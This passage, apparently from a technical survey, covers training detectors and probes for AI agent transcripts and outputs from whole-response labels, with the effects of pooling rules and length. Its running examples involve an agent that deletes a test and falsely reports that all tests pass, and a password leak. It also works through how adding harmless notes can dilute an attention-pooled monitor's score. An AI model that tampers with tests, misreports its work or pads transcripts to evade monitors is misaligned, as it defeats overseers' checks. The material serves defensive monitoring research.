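Dependence can also make learning too slow, even with plenty of labels. In *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles*, Auer, Long and Srinivasan (2000) studied the detectors from the musk experiment, which classify a part as positive if each of its measurements lies within some range. Such ranges can be learned efficiently when the parts are independent. They showed that if there is no limit on how the parts can depend on each other, no program can learn the ranges in a time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the number of parts and measurements, unless RP = NP, a widely doubted conjecture about computation, is true.

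The proof converts another hard problem, learning a formula that is true if at least one of its clauses is true, into a multiple-instance problem. An example of such a formula is "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Each combination of true and false values for A, B, C and D becomes a whole with one part per clause, and a part is positive if its clause is true for those values. The whole is then positive exactly when the formula is true. A program that could quickly learn the right ranges from these wholes could also quickly learn any formula of this kind, which computer scientists believe is impossible in general.

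Doran and Ray point out that this construction violates their condition on γ. If the facts make the first clause true and the second false, the part for the second clause is negative but only ever appears next to the positive part for the first, which is the same defect as in the edit to the test list. However, their theorem limits the number of labels, not the computing time, and their cautious learner would itself be too slow for some types of detector. The hardness result means that no general method can guarantee both speed and accuracy for every kind of dependence. It concerns worst-case data, so it does not show that typical transcripts are hard.

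### Longer transcripts need few extra labels for whole verdicts

A developer who only wants verdicts on complete transcripts is in a much better position. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) calculates how the number of labels needed for this task grows with the number of parts. It measures the flexibility of a set of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. Sets with a higher VC dimension need roughly proportionally more labels.

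Suppose the step detectors under consideration have VC dimension d, and no transcript has more than r steps. The transcript detectors built from them then have a VC dimension of at most

max(16, 2d · log₂(2er))

where e ≈ 2.718. For d = 10, this limit is about 202 for transcripts of 200 steps and 268 for transcripts of 2,000 steps. Making the transcripts ten times longer raises it by only a third.

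If each transcript has at most r steps, a set of m transcripts has at most rm steps, which detectors with VC dimension d can label in at most (erm/d)ᵈ ways. Each labelling of the steps determines one labelling of the transcripts, so the detectors can produce at most (erm/d)ᵈ labellings of the transcripts. There are 2ᵐ possible labellings, and 2ᵐ soon exceeds (erm/d)ᵈ as m grows, so the detectors can't produce them all. A larger r only slightly increases the m at which this happens.

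The theorem holds however the steps depend on each other, and for any rule that combines step labels into a verdict, as long as the learner knows the rule in advance. Sabato and Tishby also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable for some common detectors, including linear ones. By comparison, Blum and Kalai's fast method for learning ranges when the parts are independent needs labels roughly in proportion to r, so transcripts ten times as long would need about ten times as many labels.

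None of this applies to labels on steps. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of being bad, 99.996% of 2,000-step transcripts contain at least one bad step and are labelled positive. A detector that always answers "positive" is then almost always right about transcripts, but it can't identify which steps are bad. Sabato and Tishby describe the extreme case, in which every whole contains both a positive and a negative part. Every whole is then labelled positive, so the labels don't help identify which parts are positive.

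The reverse inference, from accurate step verdicts to accurate transcript verdicts, is safer, but the guarantee weakens as transcripts get longer. Doran and Ray proved that the error rate on wholes is at most the error rate on parts multiplied by the number of parts. A detector that is wrong about one step in 1,000 could therefore be wrong about as many as 20% of 200-step transcripts.

### Accurate on wholes, inaccurate on parts

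Even when the labels contain enough information about the parts, a system can be good at judging wholes without learning to judge parts. *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (Jang and Kwon, 2024) tested this on several neural networks. Each whole was a set of ten handwritten digits, and its label depended on which digits occurred together. For example, a set with both a 3 and a 5 belonged to one class, and a set with a 1 but no 7 belonged to another. The networks trained only on labels for whole sets.

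Four of the networks used attention pooling, which gives each part a learned weight, adds up the weighted features of all the parts and classifies the total. They reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.96 on wholes but only 0.54 to 0.80 on individual digits. Another network used conjunctive pooling, which classifies each part from its own features and then takes a weighted average of these predictions. It reached about 0.95 on both. In attention pooling, the final classifier is trained only on totals, so training doesn't ensure that its output for a single part is meaningful.

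The contrast is less complete than it looks from these numbers. The conjunctive network also did worse on parts (0.64) than on wholes (0.79) when measured by macro-F1, which requires definite verdicts and not just a ranking. Sets of ten clean images are also very different from transcripts of several hundred steps, and the labels on the image sets did not follow the standard assumption.

Jang and Kwon also offer a theoretical explanation. They argue that a method that has learned to label wholes can learn to label parts only if its prediction for each part uses that part's own features. Information from elsewhere may affect the part's weight but not its prediction. They conclude that conjunctive pooling meets this requirement even if the parts depend on each other. If learning to label parts has its ordinary meaning of recovering their true labels, that conclusion cannot hold for all data,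 because no pooling method could distinguish the deleted test from the edit that always accompanies it. Their requirement is more useful as a check on a detector's design, alongside Doran and Ray's condition on the data.

A second experiment by Jang and Kwon, on artificial records of web traffic, supports the requirement. When information carried over from earlier moments could affect the verdict on each moment, the score for ranking the moments fell from 0.676 to 0.523. When it could affect only the weights, the score rose to 0.714.

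For transcripts, the requirement can be too strict, because some faults, such as the password leak, can be recognised only by looking at earlier steps as well. But a detector that sees everything so far may wrongly flag step 150 of the invoice transcript because the agent deleted a test at step 140. Probes on language models are prone to this error, because the activations at each token also reflect the text before it. Training on labels for whole transcripts does not discourage the error, since the transcript is positive whichever of the two steps the probe flags.

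## Training detectors from whole-response labels

Developers can train a detector to score individual steps using only labels on whole transcripts. The detector combines its step scores into one score for the transcript, and training adjusts the detector when that score differs from the label. The method of combining the scores, called pooling, determines which step scores training raises or lowers.

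### One round of training

Suppose the agent in the invoice run ends with a report of four sentences:

1. I read the sorting code.
2. I rewrote the date comparison.
3. I ran the test suite.
4. All the original tests pass.

The fourth sentence is false because the agent deleted one of the original tests. A reviewer notices a false claim and labels the report positive, but doesn't mark the sentence. One round of training on this report has five stages:

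1. A language model reads the report, and a program records the activations for each sentence. These numbers are the sentence's features.
2. A small network turns the features of sentence i into a score pᵢ between 0 and 1. Every sentence goes through the same network.
3. A pooling rule combines the four scores into one score S for the report.
4. A loss L measures how far S is from the label. A common choice is −log S for a positive label and −log(1 − S) for a negative one.
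5. The program changes the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next report.

The adjustment reaches sentence i through the product

∂L/∂pᵢ = ∂L/∂S · ∂S/∂pᵢ

where ∂L/∂S is how much the loss changes when S changes slightly, which is the same for all four sentences. The other factor, ∂S/∂pᵢ, is how much S changes when pᵢ does, and it depends on the pooling rule. If it is zero, the sentence has no effect on this round of training.

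Five pooling rules are common:

- **Mean:** S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- **Maximum:** S = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)
- **Top-k:** S = the mean of the k largest scores
- **Noisy-or:** S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)
- **Attention:** S = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ, where aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

Top-k pooling is the maximum when k = 1 and the mean when k = n. Noisy-or gives the probability that at least one part is positive, if the parts are independent and each pᵢ is a correct probability. In attention pooling, a second small network gives each part a relevance score eᵢ, and the formula turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

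Early in training, the scores are little better than guesses. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, so the detector gives its highest score to sentence 2, even though that sentence is true. The table shows how each rule divides the training signal among the four sentences. Each sentence's share is its ∂S/∂pᵢ divided by the sum over all four. The attention weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6.

| Rule | S | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 (false) |
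|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-2 | 0.45 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Noisy-or | 0.78 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 28% |
| Attention | 0.37 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

Because the label is positive, training raises the score of every sentence the pooling rule includes. The maximum includes only one sentence, which is true, so training raises that sentence's score and provides no signal about the false one, sentence 4. Only reports with a negative label can correct this. If similar sentences about rewriting code also get the highest score in honest reports, training lowers their scores again, and sentence 4 eventually scores highest. Top-2 pooling already includes the false sentence but sends half of the signal to a true one. The mean sends three quarters of the signal to true sentences, much as copying the label to every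 sentence would.

The attention row holds for fixed weights, but training changes the weights too. A positive label raises the weights of parts that score above S (here sentences 2 and 4) and lowers the other weights. The weights and scores can therefore reinforce each other's early errors.

Under the standard assumption, a negative label applies to every part. Noisy-or makes full use of this, since its loss for a negative whole splits into one term per part:

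−log(1 − S) = −log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₂) − … − log(1 − pₙ)

This is the same loss as labelling each part negative separately. Taking the maximum lowers only the highest score in each round, so lowering the other parts' scores takes more rounds.

### Pooling scores and pooling features

The five rules above combine scores, so the detector scores each part separately first. A detector can also combine the features of all the parts into one list for the whole response and then score only that list. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) call the first method instance-based aggregation and the second embedding-based aggregation.

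The order of pooling and scoring matters for a fault such as the password leak, which takes two kinds of step. Suppose one feature is 1 for steps that read a password and another is 1 for steps that send data to an outside address. A reading step then has the features (1, 0) and a sending step has (0, 1). Taking the maximum of each feature separately gives (1, 1) for the transcript, and the final classifier can require both. A detector that scores the steps separately and takes the highest score can't check for both, because neither step is a leak by itself. Pooling features has the disadvantage that (1, 1) doesn't describe any single step, so the detector can't identify one step as the leak.

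With mean pooling, it often doesn't matter whether pooling or classification comes first. If the final classifier just multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, classifying the average of the parts' features gives the same number as averaging the classifier's raw outputs for the parts. This also holds for attention pooling, but not for max pooling, which can take each feature from a different part.

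### HaMI and the highest-scoring tokens

A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement by a language model. Many hallucination probes read activations at one fixed token, usually the last, although the wrong word may be anywhere in the answer. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) instead treats every token as a part and trains a detector, HaMI, with top-k pooling.

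A small network scores each token from 0 to 1, and HaMI averages the k highest scores. For an answer of l tokens,

k = ⌊0.1 · l⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is often summarized as the top 10% of tokens, but the answers in their main ablation averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so k was typically 2. Results were stable when they varied the fraction from 0 to 0.2. At 0, k is always 1, so the plain maximum worked about as well on answers this short.

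Training compares hallucinated answers with correct ones. If S⁺ is the pooled score of a hallucinated answer and S⁻ that of a correct one, the loss is

L = 1 − S⁺ + S⁻

The loss is zero when the hallucinated answer scores 1 and the correct one scores 0. In a correct answer, the k highest-scoring tokens are the detector's worst false alarms, so training concentrates on them.

A smoothness term adds (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)² for each pair of neighbouring tokens. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 between two tokens adds 0.64, while two jumps of 0.4 add 0.32 in total. Niu and colleagues justify the term by noting that a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. The term suits a wrong name that spans several tokens better than a single wrong digit in a date.

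Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on answers from three language models to four sets of questions: general trivia, Wikipedia-based questions, Google searches and biomedical questions. Each set supplied about 1,900 training answers and 400 test answers. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. It made most of its mistakes on answers it had labelled as hallucinated, so they had it label those again and discarded any whose label changed.

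With activations alone, HaMI reached an AUROC of 0.765 to 0.883 on whole answers, compared with 0.672 to 0.860 for SAPLMA, an earlier probe that reads only the last token. HaMI scored higher in all twelve combinations of model and question set, but by 0.023 or less in ten of them. A fuller version of HaMI reached 0.774 to 0.903. It samples several answers to the same question and strengthens the activations according to how many of the answers agree in meaning. This added 8 to 46 seconds per question.

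Much of the improvement in the fuller version comes from this agreement between answers rather than from pooling. When Niu and colleagues kept the agreement signal but read only the last token, AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.030 in four comparisons. The last token does well partly because its activations also reflect the text before it, which is short in an answer of a dozen tokens.

A replication casts some doubt on the advantage of the simpler version. When Fujikawa and Sato retrained it on their own data, it beat SAPLMA in seven of twelve comparisons and lost all four with the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Niu and colleagues had found their two largest gains, 0.093 and 0.065, on that model. The replication used more training answers and a more heavily compressed copy of the model, so it doesn't show which result is more typical.

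### Why averaging weakens a rare signal

Fujikawa and Sato's own detector pools features instead of scores. A small network computes 256 non-negative features for each token. The detector takes the maximum of each feature over all the tokens, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results. It needs only one answer per question. Yoon Kim used the same kind of pooling to classify sentences in 2014.

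Their theoretical argument compares this maximum with the mean. Suppose a feature has the value 1 at a single token and 0 at the other 199. The maximum is 1, but the mean is 0.005. The training signal shrinks by the same factor, because changing the feature at that token has only 1/200 of the effect on the pooled value. More generally, if an answer has T tokens and at most s of them activate any given feature, the squared size of the training signal under the maximum is at least

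c · (T/s)²

times its size under the mean, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on T or s. For T = 200 and s = 1, the factor (T/s)² is 40,000.

The proof assumes that the feature is exactly zero at all uninformative tokens and that both networks currently have the same parameters. Fujikawa and Sato note that the proof does not show that a network trained on many answers learns faster with the maximum. Adam, the training method they used, also rescales its adjustments, which largely cancels any difference in size that affects them all equally. The more serious problem for the mean is probably that the feature varies randomly at real uninformative tokens instead of being exactly zero, and this variation can hide a contribution of 0.005.

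In Fujikawa and Sato's experiments, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and short-answer question set. Its average lead over the four question sets was between 0.015 and 0.021, depending on the model. The maximum only worked well if the small network processed each token before pooling. When they pooled the raw activations and applied the network afterwards, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve cases. This is probably because an activation's meaning depends on the other activations at the same token, and taking the maximum of each activation separately destroys these combinations.

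Longer answers test the argument better. Fujikawa and Sato used LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and limited the answers to 256 or 1,024 tokens. The table gives AUROC on whole answers. The HaMI column shows results for the version without the agreement signal, and the last column shows results for their own detector.

| Model | Token limit | Hallucinated training answers | Last-token probe | HaMI | Mean | Maximum |
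|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 864 of 956 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 872 of 956 | 0.748 | 0.818 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 256 | 115 of 936 | 0.619 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1,024 | 69 of 986 | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 256 | 138 of 934 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,024 | 35 of 981 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

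Every method that uses all the tokens beats the last-token probe in every row. The pooling rules differ most clearly for Mistral-Nemo at 1,024 tokens, where the maximum reaches 0.849 and the mean 0.728. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two are only about 0.01 apart. About nine in ten of that model's answers contained a hallucination, so many probably contained several. Averaging weakens the signal less when more of the tokens carry it, so the small gap fits the dilution argument, although the study did not count the errors in each answer.

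The table doesn't isolate the effect of length, because Fujikawa and Sato had to change the prompt to get longer answers, and the change also affected how often the models hallucinated. The AUROC of most methods rises with the token limit, but this doesn't necessarily mean that longer answers are easier to judge. Under the higher limit, Llama 3.1 8B also averaged only 391 tokens, while the other two models averaged more than 900.

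The labels are another weakness. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini judged each answer without looking anything up. In a separate check, it agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Fujikawa and Sato acknowledge that this doesn't establish how accurate the LongFact labels are. Finding one wrong date in a 900-word answer is much harder than judging a one-sentence answer. Fujikawa and Sato also discarded answers that GPT-5 mini first called hallucinated and then called factual, so the detectors were neither trained nor tested on some of the most doubtful cases.

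With Llama 3.3 70B at 1,024 tokens, the detectors had only 35 hallucinated answers to learn from, and the test set had 75. With 75 positives, a standard approximation gives an AUROC near 0.8 a sampling error of about 0.03. The study reports an error of 0.007 for the maximum in this row, but that measures only the variation between five training runs. The maximum's lead of 0.005 over HaMI could therefore easily be chance, and even its lead of 0.046 over the mean is uncertain. Its lead of 0.121 with Mistral-Nemo is too large for sampling error to explain.

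### Adding knowledge about which parts can matter

A developer often knows more than the whole-response label, for example that some parts of the response cannot be positive. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) builds such knowledge into a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words before "Latvia" cannot be true or false because the claim is still incomplete, so a probe applied to "The" or "city" can only detect something other than truth.

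They trained the probe in three stages. For the part that detects true statements, these are:

1. A multiple-instance version of the support vector machine learns from whole labels, with true statements as the positive wholes and their tokens as the parts.
2. The program scores all tokens from the positive statements and relabels a token as positive if it is among the top-scoring share η and also belongs to the end of the statement, where the claim is made. It relabels all other tokens as negative.
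3. An ordinary support vector machine learns from these new token labels.

Two more probes are trained in the same way, one to detect false statements and the other to detect statements that are neither true nor false. A final classifier turns the three probes' outputs into probabilities.

The share η is a guess at the fraction of tokens that carry the signal, so it resembles an assumed witness rate. Copying the label to every token would be the same as setting η to 100% and ignoring the position of the claim. The cut-off applies to tokens from all positive statements together, so a statement whose tokens all score low may get no positive tokens.

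Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 language models with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as a city called Staakess. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) with the same three classes did about as well as their probe on the last token alone. When they applied both to every token, the SVM got worse, but their probe did not. The SVM had been trained only on last tokens, and its classification of a statement now depended on the highest-scoring token, which could be a word like "of" that was never used in training. A developer who trains a probe on one position and then takes the maximum over a whole transcript is likely to have the same problem.

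Each statement was short, contained a single fact and followed a fixed template, so the position of the claim was always known. Locating the relevant part of a transcript is rarely this easy, but a developer can still rule out some steps. For test tampering, they could rule out every step that only reads files, because reading a file cannot delete a test.

### Selecting passages from very long documents

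Training on long documents also takes a lot of computer memory, because the program stores intermediate results for every passage until it has calculated the adjustment. With maximum pooling, most of this storage is unnecessary, since the adjustment uses only the highest-scoring passages. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) cuts each document into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and scores them all without storing intermediate results. It then runs the network again on only the highest-scoring excerpts and learns from those. Memory use therefore depends on how many excerpts are selected rather than on the length of the document, although computing time still grows with length. The longest document in the paper's data had about 882,000 tokens.

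For each class, the detector selects the highest-scoring excerpt or averages the top three. As Cadigan and colleagues say, this guarantees that the selected excerpts drive the decision, but they may not be good reasons for it.

They could check this on two data sets that also had labels on parts. The first has labels for news sources (left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning) and separate labels for articles. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which averages a score for precision and recall over the classes. After training on 817 sources, the detector reached 0.87 on new sources but only 0.39 on individual articles, although the abstract describes the model as accurate on smaller parts. The second data set has trigger warnings, such as "violence" or "abduction", for whole stories. On passages, the detector was right 70.9% of the time on average, close to the 69.9% that Cadigan and colleagues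 list for a cross-validated classifier on the same passages and somewhat below the 74.7% of Mixtral 8x7B, a general-purpose language model.

One possible explanation for the difference is that a story deserves a violence warning if any one passage is violent, which is the standard assumption, whereas a newspaper's political label describes its output as a whole. A left-leaning newspaper also prints weather reports and neutral news. The detector can recognize the newspaper from a few typical excerpts without being able to classify other articles accurately. The two data sets also differ in other ways, including the measure of success, so the comparison is only suggestive.

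### Testing whether a detector obeys the standard assumption

A developer may choose a multiple-instance network because one bad step should make the transcript bad, but the network may have learned a different rule. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tests for this with artificial data sets. In the simplest one, a whole is positive if it contains at least one part of a certain kind. During training, every negative whole contains a conspicuous harmless part that never occurs in a positive whole. A network can therefore get every training label right either by detecting the positive parts or by calling a whole positive whenever the conspicuous part is missing.

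The standard assumption rules out the shortcut, because under it only the presence of a part, not its absence, can make a whole positive. To see which rule a network had learned, Raff and Holt moved the conspicuous part from the negative wholes to the positive ones in the test data. This keeps every correct label the same but reverses every prediction based on the shortcut.

Four popular types of network had an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test, so every positive whole example scored below every negative one. One of them was the pooling layer on which Ilse and colleagues based their well-known attention method. A fifth network, of the Hopfield type, hardly learned the training data (AUROC 0.495), so its test result of 0.488 isn't very informative, although Raff and Holt count it as a failure. Two networks passed the test with an AUROC of 1.000. They were mi-Net, which scores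 each part separately and takes the maximum, and CausalMIL, which infers a label for every part.

Real training data rarely contain such a perfect shortcut, but they may contain weaker ones. Suppose honest agents usually end their reports with "I left all tests unchanged". A detector could learn to treat reports without this sentence as suspicious, and an agent that deletes a test could then escape detection by adding it. Raff and Holt point out that attackers have evaded commercial antivirus software in a similar way, by adding harmless content to malicious files.

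Attention pooling is open to this because its weights must add up to 1, so a new part always takes some weight from the others. Suppose the step that deletes a test has a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8, and the rest of the transcript has an average score of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2. The pooled score is

0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74

Now the agent adds a harmless but conspicuous note with a score of 0.1, and the note takes half of the total weight. The other weights are halved, and the score becomes

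0.4 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.42

With a threshold of 0.5, the transcript now passes as clean, although it still contains the deletion. The maximum would stay at 0.9, and noisy-or would rise slightly. If the network pools features, the effect can be stronger, because the note's features can lower the score directly instead of only diluting it.

HaMI can also break the rule, and so can Fujikawa and Sato's max-pooling detector. HaMI averages the k highest token scores, and k grows with the length of the answer. For example, k is 2 for a 19-token answer and 3 for a 20-token answer. If the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, adding a harmless twentieth token lowers the pooled score from 0.85 to 0.60. Keeping k fixed would prevent this for answers of at least k tokens. In Fujikawa and Sato's detector, a harmless token can lower the score by activating a feature with a negative weight.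 Allowing only weights of zero or more in the final layer would prevent that, because adding a token never lowers a maximum.

A detector can pass the test without having the right rule. Plain label copying passed with a test AUROC of 0.998, although it ignores the standard assumption. A detector that strictly follows the assumption can also fail when the fault follows another rule. In a different test, a whole was positive only if it contained parts of two kinds, as in the password leak. The pooling layer of Ilse and colleagues reached an AUROC of 1.000, and mi-Net scored 0.000. To detect such faults while still taking the maximum of separate scores, a developer would have to score pairs of steps instead of single steps.

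## Why longer outputs are harder to judge

A detector that works well on short answers can raise false alarms or miss faults on long ones, depending on how it combines the scores for each part. Taking the maximum score makes a false alarm more likely with every extra part, while averaging the scores makes a fault harder to detect as harmless parts are added. Developers often train detectors and set thresholds on short texts, so they may not notice either problem until the detector is in use.

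### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a developer cuts each transcript into chunks, which are excerpts that the detector scores one at a time, and flags the transcript if any chunk crosses the threshold. Let a be the probability that the detector wrongly flags a harmless chunk. If its errors on different chunks are independent, the false-positive rate on harmless transcripts of n chunks is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

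With a = 0.1%, this rate is 1% for 10 chunks, 18% for 200 and 63% for 1,000. The rate stays at 1% for 200 chunks only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about 0.005% of harmless chunks, or one in 20,000.

In practice, a detector's errors tend to cluster in certain transcripts. An agent that maintains security software may mention attacks in many of its steps, and a detector that misfires on one of them will probably misfire on others. Suppose 5% of harmless transcripts are like this, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of their chunks and no other harmless chunks. The average over all harmless chunks is still 0.1%, but the detector flags only 4.9% of harmless 200-chunk transcripts, instead of the 18% it would flag if errors were independent.

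The developer can avoid guessing about dependence by testing the threshold on complete harmless transcripts. If a threshold chosen beforehand raises no false alarms on 300 of them, the developer can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate per transcript is below 1%, provided the 300 resemble the transcripts in use, including in length.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors on responses from three language models. Both detectors flag a response if the score crosses the threshold at any token. On S-Eval, one of the paper's two data sets, most of both detectors' false alarms fell in the longest fifth of the safe responses, as expected. Length may not be the only reason. Between 50% and 85% of the safe S-Eval responses were refusals, which are usually short, so the longest fifth probably contained most of the detailed answers on sensitive subjects.

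### One bad chunk in an average

Random variation in the scores of harmless chunks can hide a single bad chunk when scores are averaged over 200 chunks. Suppose the scores of harmless chunks follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, bad chunks follow the same curve shifted up by 4, and all scores are independent. The mean of 200 scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. One bad chunk raises that mean by 4/200 = 0.02 on average, which is easy to mistake for chance.

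The table shows how many bad transcripts each rule catches if the developer sets a separate threshold for each rule and length to keep the false-positive rate on transcripts at 1%.

| Chunks | Bad chunks | Recall with the maximum | Recall with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 82% | 14% |
| 200 | 1 | 55% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 200 | 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a transcript's score is the maximum of its chunk scores, the threshold for flagging it has to rise from 3.1 to 4.3 as transcripts grow from 10 to 1,000 chunks, so a single bad chunk crosses it less often. Using the mean works much worse, flagging bad transcripts barely more often than good ones.

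The first and last rows have the same share of bad chunks, one in ten, but the transcript in the last row is twenty times as long. Recall with the mean rises from 14% to almost 100% because averaging over more chunks cancels more of the random variation. A longer transcript hurts the mean only when it lowers the share of bad chunks.

### Thresholds that depend on length

*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examines detectors of AI-written text that average a score over tokens, and what happens when a threshold chosen for texts of one length is applied to texts of another. If a machine wrote the whole text, the signal is spread over all the tokens, so longer texts are easier to classify.

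Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 5% of human texts that are 200 tokens long, which puts it 1.64 standard deviations from the average human score. At 10 tokens, the standard deviation is about 4.5 times as large (√20), so the same threshold is only 0.37 standard deviations from the average and wrongly flags 36% of human texts. The measured rate for a detector called Binoculars was 29.4%. For another detector, based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, the average human score itself changed at short lengths, so the long-text threshold was too strict and missed more machine-written text.

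A fixed threshold can therefore raise more false alarms on short texts if the detector averages scores, and more on long texts if it takes the maximum. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) does something similar with a detector that compares a text's activations with those of stored reference examples. With a separate set of long reference examples, the detector classified longer texts substantially better and short ones no worse. But every range of lengths needs its own labelled examples, and long ones are the most expensive to label.

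### Prompts of 900,000 tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects of length on much longer texts. Its probes use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They classify user prompts, not the model's outputs, so the results apply to outputs only by analogy.

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none from the long-text sets. For the long tests, they combined short prompts with entire codebases. The harmless long texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each harmful one contained a short harmful request before, after or inside the code. They set all the thresholds on short texts, counting a false alarm on ordinary harmless text as ten times as bad as a miss.

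Their simplest probe averages one score per token over the whole text. Their attention probes have several heads, each with its own scores and attention weights, and add up the heads' weighted averages. As with the weighted collective rule, a token with a fixed advantage in weight has less influence as the text gets longer. In a text of 900,000 tokens, a token with 10,000 times the weight of each other token gets only about 1% of the total weight.

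**MultiMax** pooling replaces each head's average with its highest score. If vₕⱼ is the score that head h gives to token j, and there are H heads, then

S = maxⱼ v₁ⱼ + maxⱼ v₂ⱼ + … + maxⱼ v_Hⱼ

The maxima can come from different tokens. Adding text can raise S but never lower it, as long as the existing tokens keep their scores. This protects against dilution but lets false alarms accumulate.

**Window pooling** is a compromise. It takes the weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and then the highest of these averages. For one head with attention weights αⱼ and token scores vⱼ,

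S = maxₜ (αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

The token with 10,000 times the usual weight now gets 99.9% of the weight in any window that contains it, however long the text is. But a harmless token that happens to score high, with no more weight than its neighbours, gets only a tenth of the weight in the window's average.

| Probe | Misses, short texts | Misses, long texts | False alarms, short texts | False alarms, long texts |
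|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Windows (the selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long texts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The mean probe missed about one in seven short positives and nearly all the long ones. The attention-trained probe with a hard maximum missed none of the long positives but flagged 43.97% of the harmless long texts. The window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, had low rates of both errors.

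Changing the pooling rule after training probably causes part of the trouble with the hard maximum. A token with a very small attention weight has little effect on an attention probe's result, so training does little to correct its score even if it is far too high. The maximum ignores the weights and can pick such a token. Results for another probe, which was trained with windows, support this explanation. With a hard maximum, it flagged only 1.85% of harmless long texts and missed 1.73% of long positives.

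Error rates also depend on the choice of threshold. In an earlier analysis, Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary text as 50 times as bad as a miss. The attention-trained probe with a hard maximum then flagged 3.82% of harmless long texts instead of 43.97%, and missed 2.16% of long positives. The window probe flagged 0.37% of harmless long texts but missed 9.96% of long positives. The mean probe missed every long positive, so changing the threshold this way did not fix it.

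The window probe's false-alarm rate of 1.23% per text is impressive for texts this long. A text of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 non-overlapping windows, so if errors on them were independent, the probe could err on only about one window in seven million. The errors surely cluster in a few texts, though, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy on a typical window.

Small differences between the best probes are weak evidence that one is better than another. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the run that did best on short validation texts, and the differences among their top methods were not statistically significant. They also removed about four fifths of the long positives, which overlapped with the training data, leaving 436. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 231 long positives, in which a miss rate of 3.03% is seven misses.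 The test also favours probes that use maxima or windows, because every long positive contains one compact request in otherwise harmless text.

The last row of the table shows that attention pooling can handle long texts when trained on them. Training then cost 22 times as much, because activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the program has to keep moving them in and out. Window pooling did nearly as well after training on short texts alone, but a developer still needs labelled long texts to check whether training on short ones has worked.

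*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter version of window pooling, in which several windows must support a positive verdict. If 200 independent windows each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least two false alarms is 1.7%, compared with 18% for at least one. However, a fault that shows up in only one window no longer produces a positive verdict.

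### Dilution inside language models

A language model that reads a whole text and classifies it has no explicit pooling rule, so a developer can't calculate the effect of length in advance. Kramár and colleagues also used three Gemini models to classify the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short positives and 6.06% of long ones, so length didn't seem to be a problem for it. The cheaper Flash-Lite missed 11.37% of short positives and 55.41% of long ones.

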